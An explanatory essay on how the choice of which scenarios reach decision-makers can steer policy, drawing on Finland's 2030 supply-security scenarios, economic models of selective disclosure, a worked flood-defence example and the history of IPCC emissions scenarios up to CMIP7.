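# How the choice of which scenarios an AI presents can steer policy decisions

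## Scenarios and how a few of them reach a decision-maker

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might go, not a prediction. Governments and companies use scenarios to plan for things that are decades away, such as the height of the sea in 2100, or that would be ruinous if they happened, such as a war that closes a country's trade routes. They usually work with a handful at a time, often chosen from a much larger number that somebody modelled or imagined. Whoever chooses the handful has some influence over what the decision-makers think they are preparing for.

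The European Environment Agency traces the formal use of the word "scenario" to the late 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, described states of the world in which rival weapons systems would have to perform. Herman Kahn, one of the researchers, reportedly adopted the term when the Hollywood studios replaced it with "screenplay".

### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

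Unlike a forecast, a scenario makes no claim about how likely it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, calls a projection a forecast once someone brands it "most likely" (*Definitions and Role of Scenarios*). A scenario lets people prepare for an event without agreeing on its likelihood. In April 2026, for example, the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026), which looks after Finland's stockpiles and critical supplies, announced a fictional scenario in which Finland is drawn into a war. The agency considers such crises unlikely but severe, and it wants firms and public authorities to rehearse for one.

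The parties to a decision often do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible futures. This is called deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* widens the term to cover disputes about which model describes the system and how to value the outcomes.

This is awkward for the standard method of decision analysis, which gives each future a probability, weights the value of a policy's outcome in each future by that probability, and recommends the policy with the highest total. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, gives two reasons why the method fails over long periods. First, experts are bad at assigning the probabilities. Of eight projections for the year 2000 that a panel made in 1964, seven failed, including mining on the Moon and regional control of the weather. Second, the parties can see which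 probabilities favour the policy they already want, so they argue for those.

Scenario planning examines how each plan would fare in several possible futures, without assigning them probabilities. The best-known success is Shell, which reacted faster than its rivals to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through such a scenario. This is a practitioner's anecdote, not a controlled test, but it shows what the method is for. It also shows that the method depends on which scenarios are included, since Shell gained because its set contained a price collapse.

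### From a million futures to five

Finland's emergency supply agency is one of the few organisations to leave a record of how it arrived at its scenarios. In 2017 it worked with Capful, a management consultancy, on scenarios for 2030 that were to inform both a government decision and the agency's own planning. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2022), Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe the method, which they developed. The agency published the scenarios in 2018 as *Huoltovarmuuden skenaariot 2030*, under its Finnish name, Huoltovarmuuskeskus.

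The team started from existing reports and twenty expert interviews, and sorted the developments that came up by impact and uncertainty. The ten that scored highest, including the world economy and the security situation, became factors, and the team defined four possible levels for each. The levels for security were territorial wars, hybrid conflicts, more terrorism and a general calming. Ten factors with four levels each make 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. These combinations were the scenario pool, which is the full set of scenarios generated or collected before anyone selects from it.

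The pool of scenarios is limited even before any are filtered out. Eleven trends, including ageing and urbanisation, counted as certain, so they hold in every combination. None of the ten factors concerns disease, although two of the twenty interviewees came from Helsinki's hospital district. A pandemic was therefore never in the pool as a factor, and more care in the later steps could not have added it. After COVID-19, the National Emergency Supply Agency's *The new normal of security of supply* described a crisis whose scope and impacts "no one had anticipated". The agency also judged the effects on Finland's supplies relatively minor up to then, with exceptions, so the omission may have done little harm.

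Selection here means those later steps of filtering, grouping, picking and ranking, which turn the pool into the shown set, the few scenarios that the decision-maker sees.

The first step was to filter the combinations. Capful's staff rated every pair of levels from −3 (the two can hardly coexist) to 3 (they fit well together), which took 720 judgements, and the agency's people discussed the ratings and revised some of them. A combination's score is the mean over its 45 pairs, and the program kept the 10,000 best, just under one per cent. This dropped the futures whose parts the raters thought did not belong together. Seeve and Vilkkumaa prefer consistency to probability because, they argue, estimates of likelihood pull a set towards business as usual, whereas open-minded raters may let quite strange futures through. That seems right, but the ratings cover only pairs, so a future that makes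 sense because of a chain of three events gets no credit for the chain. Rating triples as well would have taken 7,680 more judgements.

The next step was to group the combinations and pick a few. An optimisation program could have found four that together contained all forty levels, but the client wanted five, including some with mixtures that the filter might have thrown out. The team therefore picked by hand, using a two-dimensional map of the 10,000 surviving combinations that captures about 31 per cent of the variation among them. Two of the final five are close together on this map and differ mostly in ways it doesn't show.

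The team merged nine variants into five scenarios, and the nine still appear in the method pages at the back of the published report. Two of them describe a world under Eastern dominance, one with polarisation and the other with the East as a balancing force. The summary at the front combines these two into a single scenario, "Dominance of the East", which leaves out the balancing role and has China, Russia and the Islamic states unite to break the West's position.

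Someone then has to order and name the five scenarios. Huoltovarmuuskeskus tells readers not to rank them by probability, desirability or importance, but its printed list still puts "Global interdependence", the calmest of the five, first. Scenario names can steer readers much more strongly than these do. In the 1990s, an international group of scholars that wanted to recommend a transition to sustainability called one family of its scenarios "Barbarization" and another "Great Transition".

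Writing a scenario out as a story narrows the possibilities further. Each of the five Finnish scenarios became a three-phase story covering 2018 to 2030. "Global interdependence" begins with a financial crisis in the developing countries that exposes China's weakness, and ends in slower, more regulated globalisation. The world could presumably reach that ending without the crisis, and a planner might prepare differently if it did. In discussing Kahn's own work, the RAND study makes the general point that a narrative leaves out the paths its writer had no time or inclination to describe.

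In the last step, the government sets the objectives for security of supply in a decision. It issues one about every five years and did so in 2018, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *The NESA's strategy for 2024–2027* (2024). The agency expected only part of the scenario work to be used in that decision. More of it went into workshops where each critical industry wrote a contingency plan for each of the five futures. The agency then used these plans to list the measures needed in all five.

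That list depends on which five scenarios were chosen, because it holds what all five have in common. Adding a sixth could remove a measure from the list, and a measure that matters only in a future outside the five could never appear on it. How much the choice of scenarios changed the plans in practice is unknown. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report that participants liked the method, but that doesn't show how the plans would have differed with another five scenarios.

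### Selection, framing, agenda-setting and lying

People easily confuse the selection of scenarios with three other ways of steering a decision. Suppose a town near the mouth of a river has to decide about its flood wall. Its engineers have modelled two hundred floods, and the council will read a brief that describes three of them.

All three floods in the brief come from heavy rain upstream, and the present wall holds in each. The brief leaves out floods in which a storm at sea pushes water up the river mouth while the river is already high. This omission is a case of selection, since the brief's statements are all true and its scenarios are sound.

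Framing means describing the same facts in different words or against a different reference point. A flood with a one per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in thirty years. The council may well react differently to the two figures, even though either can be calculated from the other.

Agenda-setting is choosing which policies may come to a vote. A chair who allows motions to raise the wall or leave it alone, but not to buy out the lowest-lying houses, has set the agenda, even if the brief described all two hundred floods. In practice, the choice of scenarios can also affect the agenda, because a council that has never read about a storm surge is unlikely to ask for a surge barrier.

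A lie needs a false statement, for example that the highest flood on record reached three metres when the gauge shows four.

The four also differ in how a sceptical councillor could detect them. The councillor can catch a lie by checking the records, a frame by rewording the brief, and a narrow agenda by asking what else the town might do. Selection can't be detected from the brief alone, because the brief leaves out the other hundred and ninety-seven floods. The councillor would need the engineers' files to tell whether the three floods it describes are a fair sample. Selection can also be unintentional, since an engineer who has spent a career on rivers may pick three river floods without thinking about it.

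### Selection rules

Somebody has to choose which scenarios to present, because readers can only take in a few. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) cites a common recommendation of at most three to five. Computer models produce far more than can be used in most decisions, according to *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016). Computing time also limits the number when each future has to be run through a slow simulation, such as a model of the climate or a river basin.

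Planners who choose scenarios cannot avoid judging how likely they are. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that anyone who omits a scenario as too unlikely has made an unwritten judgement of probability. They find the same problem at the UK's National Grid. Its outlook manager said in 2014 that the company attached no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to believe each was equally plausible, which is also a judgement about likelihood.

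The remaining choice is which selection rule to use, meaning the stated criterion for picking scenarios from the pool. Sensible rules can select entirely different scenarios. Seeve and Vilkkumaa work through an invented electricity company with three factors (its competitors, the rate at which customers leave, and technology) and 36 possible combinations of their levels. Their rule picks the smallest set that covers every level of every factor and, among sets of that size, the one whose least consistent scenario scores highest. It yields four scenarios that each score 2.33 for consistency. Another four, none of them in the first set, also cover every level and have a higher average, 2.42, but their lowest score is only 2. A planner who cared about the average would prefer the second set.

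The two sets come from the same pool and the same ratings, but they differ in a way that would matter to the company's board. The second set includes the most consistent of all 36 futures, in which the competitors are the traditional ones, few customers leave and digital change is gradual. The first set leaves it out, and the closest future it contains has more customers leaving. A board shown only the first set would therefore not quite see a future in which things stay much as they are.

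Carlsen and colleagues combine two other rules by picking futures that differ widely from one another and in which the proposed policies do badly. According to *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, choosing without a clear rule typically produces either a set in which every scenario lies close to business as usual or one that mixes mild and extreme futures arbitrarily.

There are good reasons to pick scenarios by hand, as the Finns did. Participants may want the set to include business as usual or the future they most hope for, and they may distrust and then ignore a set produced by an opaque program. But an outsider cannot rerun a choice made by hand. With a stated rule and access to the pool, anyone can recompute the shown set and see what a different rule would have shown. Without them, it is hard to rebut the suggestion in the blog post *Rah Simple Scenarios* that scenario planning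 is popular partly because insiders can usually get the message they want from it. The post offers this as a guess, and the Finnish record gives no sign of it. Outsiders can check that record only because the agency published its factors and its nine variants. The best documented example is the IPCC, where, according to the chapter *Scenarios* (2022), the structure and assumptions of a small group of models already constrain which futures reach policy-makers.

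In the Finnish project, the slow work was the interviews, the 720 ratings and the writing of the stories, all done by people. The search was fast, since Seeve and Vilkkumaa's program gets through fourteen factors, some 268 million combinations, in under ten seconds on a laptop. A language model can now draft the ratings and the stories as well, so the pool of scenarios can grow with little extra work. The council still has one evening to read the brief, so as the pool grows, it sees the same number of scenarios but a smaller share of the total.

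A larger pool of scenarios gives more room for choice in which ones to present. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick five scenarios from fifty, and about 26 quadrillion ways to pick five from five thousand. A diligent councillor could read fifty one-page scenarios in an afternoon and form a view of the five presented. Nobody will read five thousand, so a program tends to make the selection too, as when a panel of AI models chose a single energy pathway for Germany. Because scenarios are easy to generate, a sceptic can also use a second model to produce some that the brief lacks. These are only candidates for what was omitted, though, and finding out what the first system actually had and left out requires a saved copy of its pool.

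## A worked example: six futures, three policies, three winners

Suppose the town at the river mouth now has to plan for a rising sea, and its engineers have modelled six futures, from s1 (the lowest rise) to s6 (the highest). The council can build a high wall at once, build defences in stages, or wait and buy insurance. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in each future, in millions of euros. All the numbers are invented. The figure in brackets is the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does in that future than the best of the three policies. In s1, for example, waiting gains 6 and the wall loses 5, so the wall's regret is 11.

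| Policy | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | Total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | −5 (11) | −2 (6) | 0 (3) | 3 (1) | 6 (0) | 9 (0) | 11 | 11 |
| Staged defences | −1 (7) | 1 (3) | 3 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 (3) | 2 (7) | 12 | 7 |
| Wait and insure | 6 (0) | 4 (0) | 2 (1) | 1 (3) | 0 (6) | −6 (15) | 7 | 15 |

One common decision rule is to choose the policy with the highest average, which amounts to treating the futures as equally likely. Another, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and staged defences are the best choice under both rules.

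Suppose the brief has room for only three futures, and the engineers sensibly include a low, a middle and a high one. The next table shows three ways to do this. Each cell lists the wall first, then staged defences, then waiting.

| Futures shown | Totals | Largest regrets | Worst results | Winner on total and on regret | Winner on worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 11, 12, 7 | 11, 7, 15 | −5, −1, −6 | Staged defences | Staged defences |
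| s2, s4, s6 | 10, 7, −1 | 6, 7, 15 | −2, 1, −6 | High wall | Staged defences |
| s1, s3, s5 | 1, 5, 8 | 11, 7, 6 | −5, −1, 0 | Wait and insure | Wait and insure |
| s2, s3, s5 | 4, 7, 6 | 6, 3, 6 | −2, 1, 0 | Staged defences | Staged defences |

Each policy wins once, and all three sets cover a wide range of futures. The first two sets both take every second future, but the wall wins if the engineers start at s2 and waiting wins if they start at s1. The last two sets have different winners although they differ only in their low future.

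Leaving out a single future is enough to change the winner. Without s1, the totals are 16, 13 and 1 and the largest regrets are 6, 7 and 15, so the wall wins on both measures. Without s6, the totals are 2, 10 and 13 and the largest regrets are 11, 7 and 6, so waiting wins on both.

The regret rule is especially sensitive to the two ends of the range. If the brief showed only s1 and s6, the largest regrets would be 11, 7 and 15, the same as with all six, so the four futures in between make no difference. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for decisions about an amount, such as how much generating capacity to buy. The cost functions must be convex, which roughly means that each further step away from the ideal amount costs at least as much as the last. Two extreme scenarios then almost entirely determine the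 answer, so anyone who wanted to influence the decision would do best to argue about those two. The paper's main example is the electricity capacity that Great Britain procures several years ahead, which the authorities were using this method to decide at the time.

The choice of policy also depends on the decision rule. A cautious council might pick the policy with the best worst case. In the first set of three, the worst result is −2 for the wall and 1 for staged defences, so this council would choose staged defences, although the wall wins under the other two rules. The wall can't win under the worst-case rule in any set that includes s1 or s2, so an engineer who wanted the wall and had to show at least one low future would need a council that decides by averages or by regret. Waiting is easier to promote because it wins in the second set under all three rules.

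A policy that did best in all six futures would win whichever ones the council saw. In this example, the result is easy to manipulate because each policy is best in two futures and the totals are close. But the choice of scenarios has also changed the ranking of policies in some real planning studies. An auditor could measure how fragile a ranking is by tallying which policy wins under each set of futures that could be shown.

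### When a sceptical reader is enough

A councillor who finds no errors in the numbers in these briefs could still ask why the engineers picked those three futures. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions this kind of suspicion leads an adviser to reveal everything they know.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more the buyer buys. He may withhold data but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it. This holds because the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses reports is also right on average. An opinion that is right on average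 and never too low can't ever be too high, so the buyer ends up with the same opinion as under full disclosure.

The same would happen in the town if the council knew there were six futures and had time to read about all of them. If the engineers left out s1, the council would notice and assume the wall did terribly there, so the engineers might as well show s1.

This depends on the buyer noticing that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests modelling a salesman whose stock of data the buyer can't check, but leaves that to others.

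Suppose there is an even chance that the wall would fail in a storm surge and, independently, an even chance that the engineers have studied the question. If they have, they will publish a good result and hide a bad one. If the council hears nothing, either the engineers did no study (a prior probability of one half) or they did one and found that the wall would fail (one quarter). The wall fails in half of the first cases and all of the second, so a council that reasons correctly puts the chance of failure at two-thirds. Had it known that the study existed, it would have taken the silence as proof that the wall would fail. The engineers therefore gain by hiding a bad result, even from a council that reasons correctly. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) credits economists writing in the 1980s with the general result that full disclosure breaks down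 when the reader is unsure whether the adviser is informed.

Full disclosure also fails when the reader lacks the time for it. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the salesman always reports the most favourable few. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A council shown three floods out of two hundred could reason in the same way only if it knew that there were two hundred. It could then assume that the wall would do no better in the other 197 than in the worst of the three.

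### What a larger pool is worth to the adviser

Suppose that each future in the pool yields an estimate of what the wall is worth, and that the estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true value. An adviser who favours the wall shows the council the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations too high with a pool of ten, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand. If the adviser has to show three estimates, the average of the highest three is about 1.1 standard deviations too high with a pool of ten, 2.2 with a hundred and 3.0 with a thousand.

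So a larger pool lets the adviser exaggerate more without saying anything false, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Going from a thousand estimates to ten thousand adds only about 0.6. These figures assume that the estimates are independent, but futures from one model usually aren't. A thousand slight variations on ten basic futures would give the adviser little more room to exaggerate than the ten. Scenarios also aren't really measurements of a single true quantity, as the evidence in these theories is, so the figures apply to them only roughly, though the adviser's incentive is the same.

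The harm from the exaggeration depends mainly on whether the reader knows the size of the pool. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) find that a reader can be better off seeing the highest few observations from a larger pool than seeing the same number drawn at random. With normally distributed errors, the highest value becomes more predictable as the pool grows. Its standard deviation is about 0.59 with ten draws and 0.35 with a thousand, compared with 1 for a single random draw. A reader who knows the pool size can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a better estimate than a random draw would have given.

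This doesn't hold for every kind of error. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, the highest value becomes less predictable as the pool grows, and selection harms even a reader who corrects for it. The Gumbel distribution is the dividing case, where picking the highest value shifts the error upwards without changing its spread, so a reader who corrects for the shift learns exactly as much as from a random draw.

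Suppose the town's wall is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment, the two possible values lie two standard deviations apart, and building a bad wall is as bad as rejecting a good one. With one random estimate, the council should approve the wall if the estimate is above the midpoint between the two values. It will then approve a bad wall 16 per cent of the time and reject a good one equally often. If the adviser shows the best of ten estimates and the council knows it, the council should require a much higher estimate. It will then approve a bad wall about 5 per cent of the time and reject a good one about 3 per cent of the time. But if the council mistakes the best of ten for a random estimate, it will approve a bad wall 82 per cent of the time.

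A little unnoticed selection can be harmless. In the 2018 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that in a balanced case like this one, a reader who mistakes the better of two estimates for a random one loses nothing, because the gain from approving more good projects exactly offsets the loss from approving more bad ones. If the errors are normally distributed, a reader who is initially strongly inclined to refuse can even gain, because the exaggeration corrects for some of that reluctance. The adviser always benefits from a larger pool that the reader doesn't notice, because approval becomes more likely whether or not the project is good.

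### Advisers who are only slightly biased

The advisers so far want approval whatever the truth is, but a real adviser usually cares about getting the decision right and only leans one way. Haghtalab and colleagues model this second kind of adviser, who knows many anecdotes (true pieces of evidence scattered around the truth) and passes exactly one to the reader. Both want an action that fits the facts, but the adviser's ideal action is always a fixed amount higher or lower than the reader's.

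In equilibrium, the adviser aims at a point some distance from the truth and sends the anecdote closest to that point. The reader knows roughly how far the adviser leans, subtracts that amount, and is right on average. With a large pool, even a small disagreement between them leads to extreme anecdotes. Anecdotes become scarcer further from the truth, so the one closest to the adviser's target tends to fall short of it. In equilibrium, the average shortfall must equal the disagreement. If the adviser has thousands of anecdotes, there is nearly always one right next to any moderate target, so the shortfall there is close to zero. The adviser has to aim far out, where anecdotes are scarce even in a large pool, before the shortfall matches even a modest disagreement.

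This doesn't fool the reader but may make their estimate less precise, and how much again depends on the tails. With normally distributed anecdotes, a reader does better to consult a sufficiently well-informed expert, however biased, than a like-minded adviser who knows little. With the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, an expert whose preferences are different enough is worse than a like-minded adviser with only two anecdotes. In Haghtalab and colleagues' units, the most extreme of a very large number of anecdotes leaves an error variance of about 1.6 after correction, compared with 0.5 for whichever of two anecdotes is closer to the truth.

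### Whether real readers make the correction

All of this assumes a reader who reasons perfectly. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on 414 students in New York. In each round, one player saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some lettered balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45 per cent of the balls in the red urn and 10 per cent of those in the yellow one. This player could show a partner one of the drawn balls, or three in some sessions, and earned more the higher the partner rated the chance that the urn was red. The partner earned more for an accurate guess, and always knew how many balls the first player had to choose from.

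When the first player had just one ball and showed an A, the partners put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is correct. With fifty balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A more than 99 per cent of the time, so an A from a player who always shows the best ball is almost no evidence about the urn, and the guess should be close to 0.5. The partners' average guess was 0.64. A guess above 0.5 was partly justified, because a minority of players with a yellow urn chose not to show their best balls. Given how players actually behaved, the guesses were still about ten percentage points too high.

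When players could show three balls, the correlation between the partner's guess and the truth was 0.59 if they had only three to choose from, 0.62 with ten and 0.15 with fifty. A partner who had responded perfectly to what the players did would have reached 0.39 with fifty, so the selection and the partners' mistakes both lowered the correlation. Going from one shown ball to three raised it from 0.26 to 0.62 with ten balls to choose from, but made no significant difference with fifty. This suggests that presenting three scenarios instead of one may not be a safeguard when the pool is large. The students also knew the size of the pool and learned after every round what the other player had held, advantages that a council usually lacks.

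Rules that require an adviser to disclose something don't help much here. Farina and colleagues point out that players with a large pool already showed as many balls as they were allowed to, and the problem was which ones they showed. Haghtalab and colleagues find that the problem disappears if the adviser can bindingly commit to a way of choosing evidence before seeing it. The adviser then does best to promise the most informative anecdote, however far apart the two sides' preferences are. For common distributions and a large enough pool, that is the anecdote closest to the adviser's own best estimate. The town's engineers could do the equivalent by publishing a selection rule before they run their models, as long as the council can check that they followed it.

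## How the IPCC chose its emissions scenarios, 1990 to 2026

To project the climate of 2100, a climate model needs figures for the greenhouse gases that people will emit by then. Nobody knows those figures, so modellers run a few scenarios written as pathways, which are sequences over time, such as yearly emissions. Since 1989, the IPCC and the researchers around it have put together six sets of scenarios.

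These sets matter well outside climate science. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke lists uses including national climate assessments, stress tests of commercial banks, and the sea-level rise estimates that local governments use for coastal planning. The engineers in the town at the river mouth would probably start from these sets too.

### From four scenarios to forty

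An expert group used one American and one Dutch model to write four scenarios, known as SA90, for the IPCC's first report in 1990. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), one was a business-as-usual future with fairly high emissions, and policy lowered emissions in the other three.

In 1991 the IPCC asked for an update. The six new scenarios, IS92a to IS92f, all came from the American model and, at the IPCC's request, included no new climate policy. They were baseline scenarios, against which researchers measure the effect of a policy, and they differed in their social and economic assumptions. Their carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from about 17 to 131 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 22 billion in 1990.

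In 1994, reviewers for the IPCC advised researchers to use the full range of the six IS92 scenarios, since there was no objective basis for calling any of them more likely than the rest. Many studies nevertheless used only IS92a and called it "business as usual". IS92a was in the middle of the set for global population, economic growth and emissions, but not for some of its regional assumptions. The six scenarios covered a wide range of emissions, but the reviewers noted that none came close to closing the income gap between developing and industrialised countries. Over a century, income per person in the developing countries rose from 6 per cent of that in the industrialised countries to only 17 to 26 per cent.

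In September 1996 the IPCC ordered another set of scenarios, which it published in 2000 in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). Nebojsa Nakicenovic of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) led the work. The IPCC lists more than fifty people from 18 countries on the writing team, which included six modelling groups and several lead authors from its earlier scenario work. The IPCC also advertised in scientific journals for other participants.

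The team began with a database of more than 400 published scenarios. It warned that their spread might partly reflect how many studies had taken IS92a as their reference. If so, the earlier selection had influenced the pool for the next one. The team then wrote four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional and whether the economy or the environment took priority. The modelling groups turned these into 40 scenarios. The terms of reference again ruled out climate policy. The complaint about incomes had some effect, since the income gap between regions narrows substantially in the A1 storyline.

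Climate modellers couldn't run forty scenarios, and they needed some before the report was ready. In 1998 the IPCC's leadership decided to release drafts early, and the team picked one scenario, called a marker, for each storyline. According to the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001, the choice depended on which first attempt best reflected the storyline and on the features of particular models. An outsider would find it hard to apply these criteria and arrive at the same four markers.

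The IPCC made its next choices in Kathmandu in March 2000, at the meeting where it approved the report's summary, a text that governments go through line by line. It merged two groups of scenarios into a single fossil-intensive group, A1FI, and added one illustrative scenario for A1FI and another for A1T, a group in which most energy comes from non-fossil sources.

These two additions came too late for the detailed climate models. Most modelling groups had the time and computing power to run only two of the four markers, A2 and B2, although the IPCC ran all six scenarios through a simple climate model. In A2 and B2 the population grows all century and technology changes relatively slowly, whereas in A1 and B1 the population peaks around 2050 and new technology spreads faster. Running only A2 and B2 did not affect the models' physics, because climate models work from emissions and other physical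 inputs, but it left few detailed climate results for a world with a falling population.

Picking early caused another problem, because the team lowered the emissions in B1 after the climate modellers had received a draft. The final version leads to almost 20 per cent less warming by 2100 than that draft.

### The dispute over probabilities

The IPCC described all forty SRES scenarios as equally valid and gave none a probability. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, thought this was a mistake. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that a sensible response to warming has to start from how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument by Schneider and others that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will assign their own, without the techniques that help experts control well-known biases.

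In testimony to a US Senate committee, Schneider (2003) showed that the likelihood of dangerous warming depends a good deal on the analyst's choice of emissions scenarios and of climate sensitivity, which is the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He combined each of two scenarios, A1FI and A1T, with sensitivities of 1.1, 2.0 and 6.8 °C, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a published estimate. He treated warming above 3.5 °C as dangerous. With the highest sensitivity, both scenarios pass that threshold around 2040. With the middle one, A1FI passes it before 2100. The sensitivities had probabilities but the scenarios didn't, so the six resulting curves couldn't be combined into one estimate of the risk. Schneider wanted researchers to work on such an estimate next, though he expected the answers to remain controversial for a long time.

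Two months after Schneider's 2001 article, two SRES authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that the job was to study every potential outcome, not to guess which was most likely. One of their reasons was that societies react to what they learn. Unlike a probability for climate sensitivity, a probability for a high-emissions future is partly a forecast of how the report's readers will respond to it.

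In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the same two objections as the earlier RAND study, that experts assign probabilities badly and that the parties favour whichever probabilities suit them. They added that decision-makers who rely on bad probabilities may prepare for too few futures.

Lempert and colleagues would rather start with a policy and ask how likely a bad future would have to be for another policy to be better. In the example of the town's flood defences, suppose the two highest futures, s5 and s6, are equally likely, and the other four are equally likely among themselves. The high wall then beats staged defences, on average, only if the combined chance of s5 and s6 is above about 35 per cent. The councillors only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below that threshold. But the result still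 depends on which futures the engineers modelled. Lempert and colleagues accept this, and advise a critical reviewer to ask which plausible models, values and policies the analysts neglected.

Schneider was right about how users treat scenarios. They had already treated IS92a as "business as usual" against explicit advice, and many later treated RCP8.5, a high-end scenario, as the expected future. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) collected experts' subjective judgements and found that experts don't regard the scenarios as equally likely either. It is much less clear whether official probabilities would have served users better, since expert opinion about what is plausible has changed a great deal since 2000.

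### The research community takes over

In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios itself and limited its role to facilitating researchers' work on them. The chapter *Scenarios* attributes this partly to the modellers, who convinced the IPCC's chair that they could coordinate the work. They founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium for this purpose. Two of its three founders had been SRES authors.

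Many of the same people stayed because few others could do the job. The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy, land use and climate together to produce emissions pathways. The IPCC's 2014 report refers to about thirty of these models, most developed in Europe, the United States and Japan. Most leaders of the modelling groups had been IPCC authors, and some had worked on its scenarios since the 1990s. The new arrangement brought them even closer together, and for a few years they met almost every other month through IPCC-sponsored meetings and large EU-funded projects.

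The way the scenarios were published changed more than the group of people developing them did. SRES was a single 600-page report with a summary that governments approved. Its successors appeared in workshop reports, journal articles and special issues, so governments no longer had a single text to approve.

The researchers selected the first set under the new arrangement, the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), from published scenarios. They chose them mainly for their radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the radiation entering and leaving the Earth's surface and atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. The names RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5 give the approximate forcing in 2100. The researchers wanted to span a wide range of forcing so that climate modellers could start work while others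 were still writing the social and economic storylines.

Each RCP came from a different model, and nobody harmonised the assumptions about population or economic growth behind them, so the differences between two RCPs can't be attributed to climate policy alone. Politics also affected the choice of the lowest pathway, RCP2.6. Policy negotiators favoured it because it was compatible with the goal of limiting warming to 2 °C, but the researchers accepted it only after a scientific check.

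Researchers took until 2016 to finish the storylines, five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Combining these with seven levels of forcing gives a grid of 35 cells, some of which have no scenario. The researchers selected eight scenarios from this grid for the climate models behind the IPCC's sixth assessment, and gave four of them priority. Most modelling teams ran those four, which became by far the most used.

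### The seven scenarios of 2026

The current set of scenarios belongs to the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues designed the set and describe how they did so in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026).

Computing time limited the number of scenarios to seven. The designers ask for all seven to be run to 2150, ideally at least five times each to separate the effect of emissions from natural variability, which makes at least 35 long simulations per model. Emulators, faster programs that imitate the detailed models, may eventually relax this limit. For now they work poorly for daily weather data and for futures in which temperature peaks and then falls, because the detailed models have produced few such runs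 to train them on.

The work began at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. The project then enlarged its steering committee and set up an advisory group of about 80 people from around the world. It presented its first ideas in two webinars that September, sent a draft to the advisory group late in the year, and opened another draft to scientists and other users in May 2024. The journal that published the final design in April 2026 also held a public review.

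At this stage the scenarios were mostly descriptions in words. From September 2024, integrated assessment modellers turned them into numbers, ideally producing more than one version of each. A working group of their consortium organised the checking of these versions and the selection of a marker for each scenario, and the designers discussed the result with representatives of CMIP and likely users. Each marker was meant to represent its scenario's description accurately. Several versions could presumably do that, much as in 1998.

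The project released the emissions data on 1 September 2026. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran them through a simple climate model to estimate the warming under each scenario. The table gives his results from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), with the 5–95 per cent range in brackets.

| Scenario | Course of emissions | Model behind the marker | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
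| High | As high as plausible, with current policies rolled back | GCAM | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | WITCH | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | IMAGE | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | COFFEE | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2 °C | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
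| Low-to-Negative | Passes 1.5 °C by more than Very Low, then large net removals of greenhouse gases | AIM | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible, then returns towards it | REMIND-MAgPIE | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

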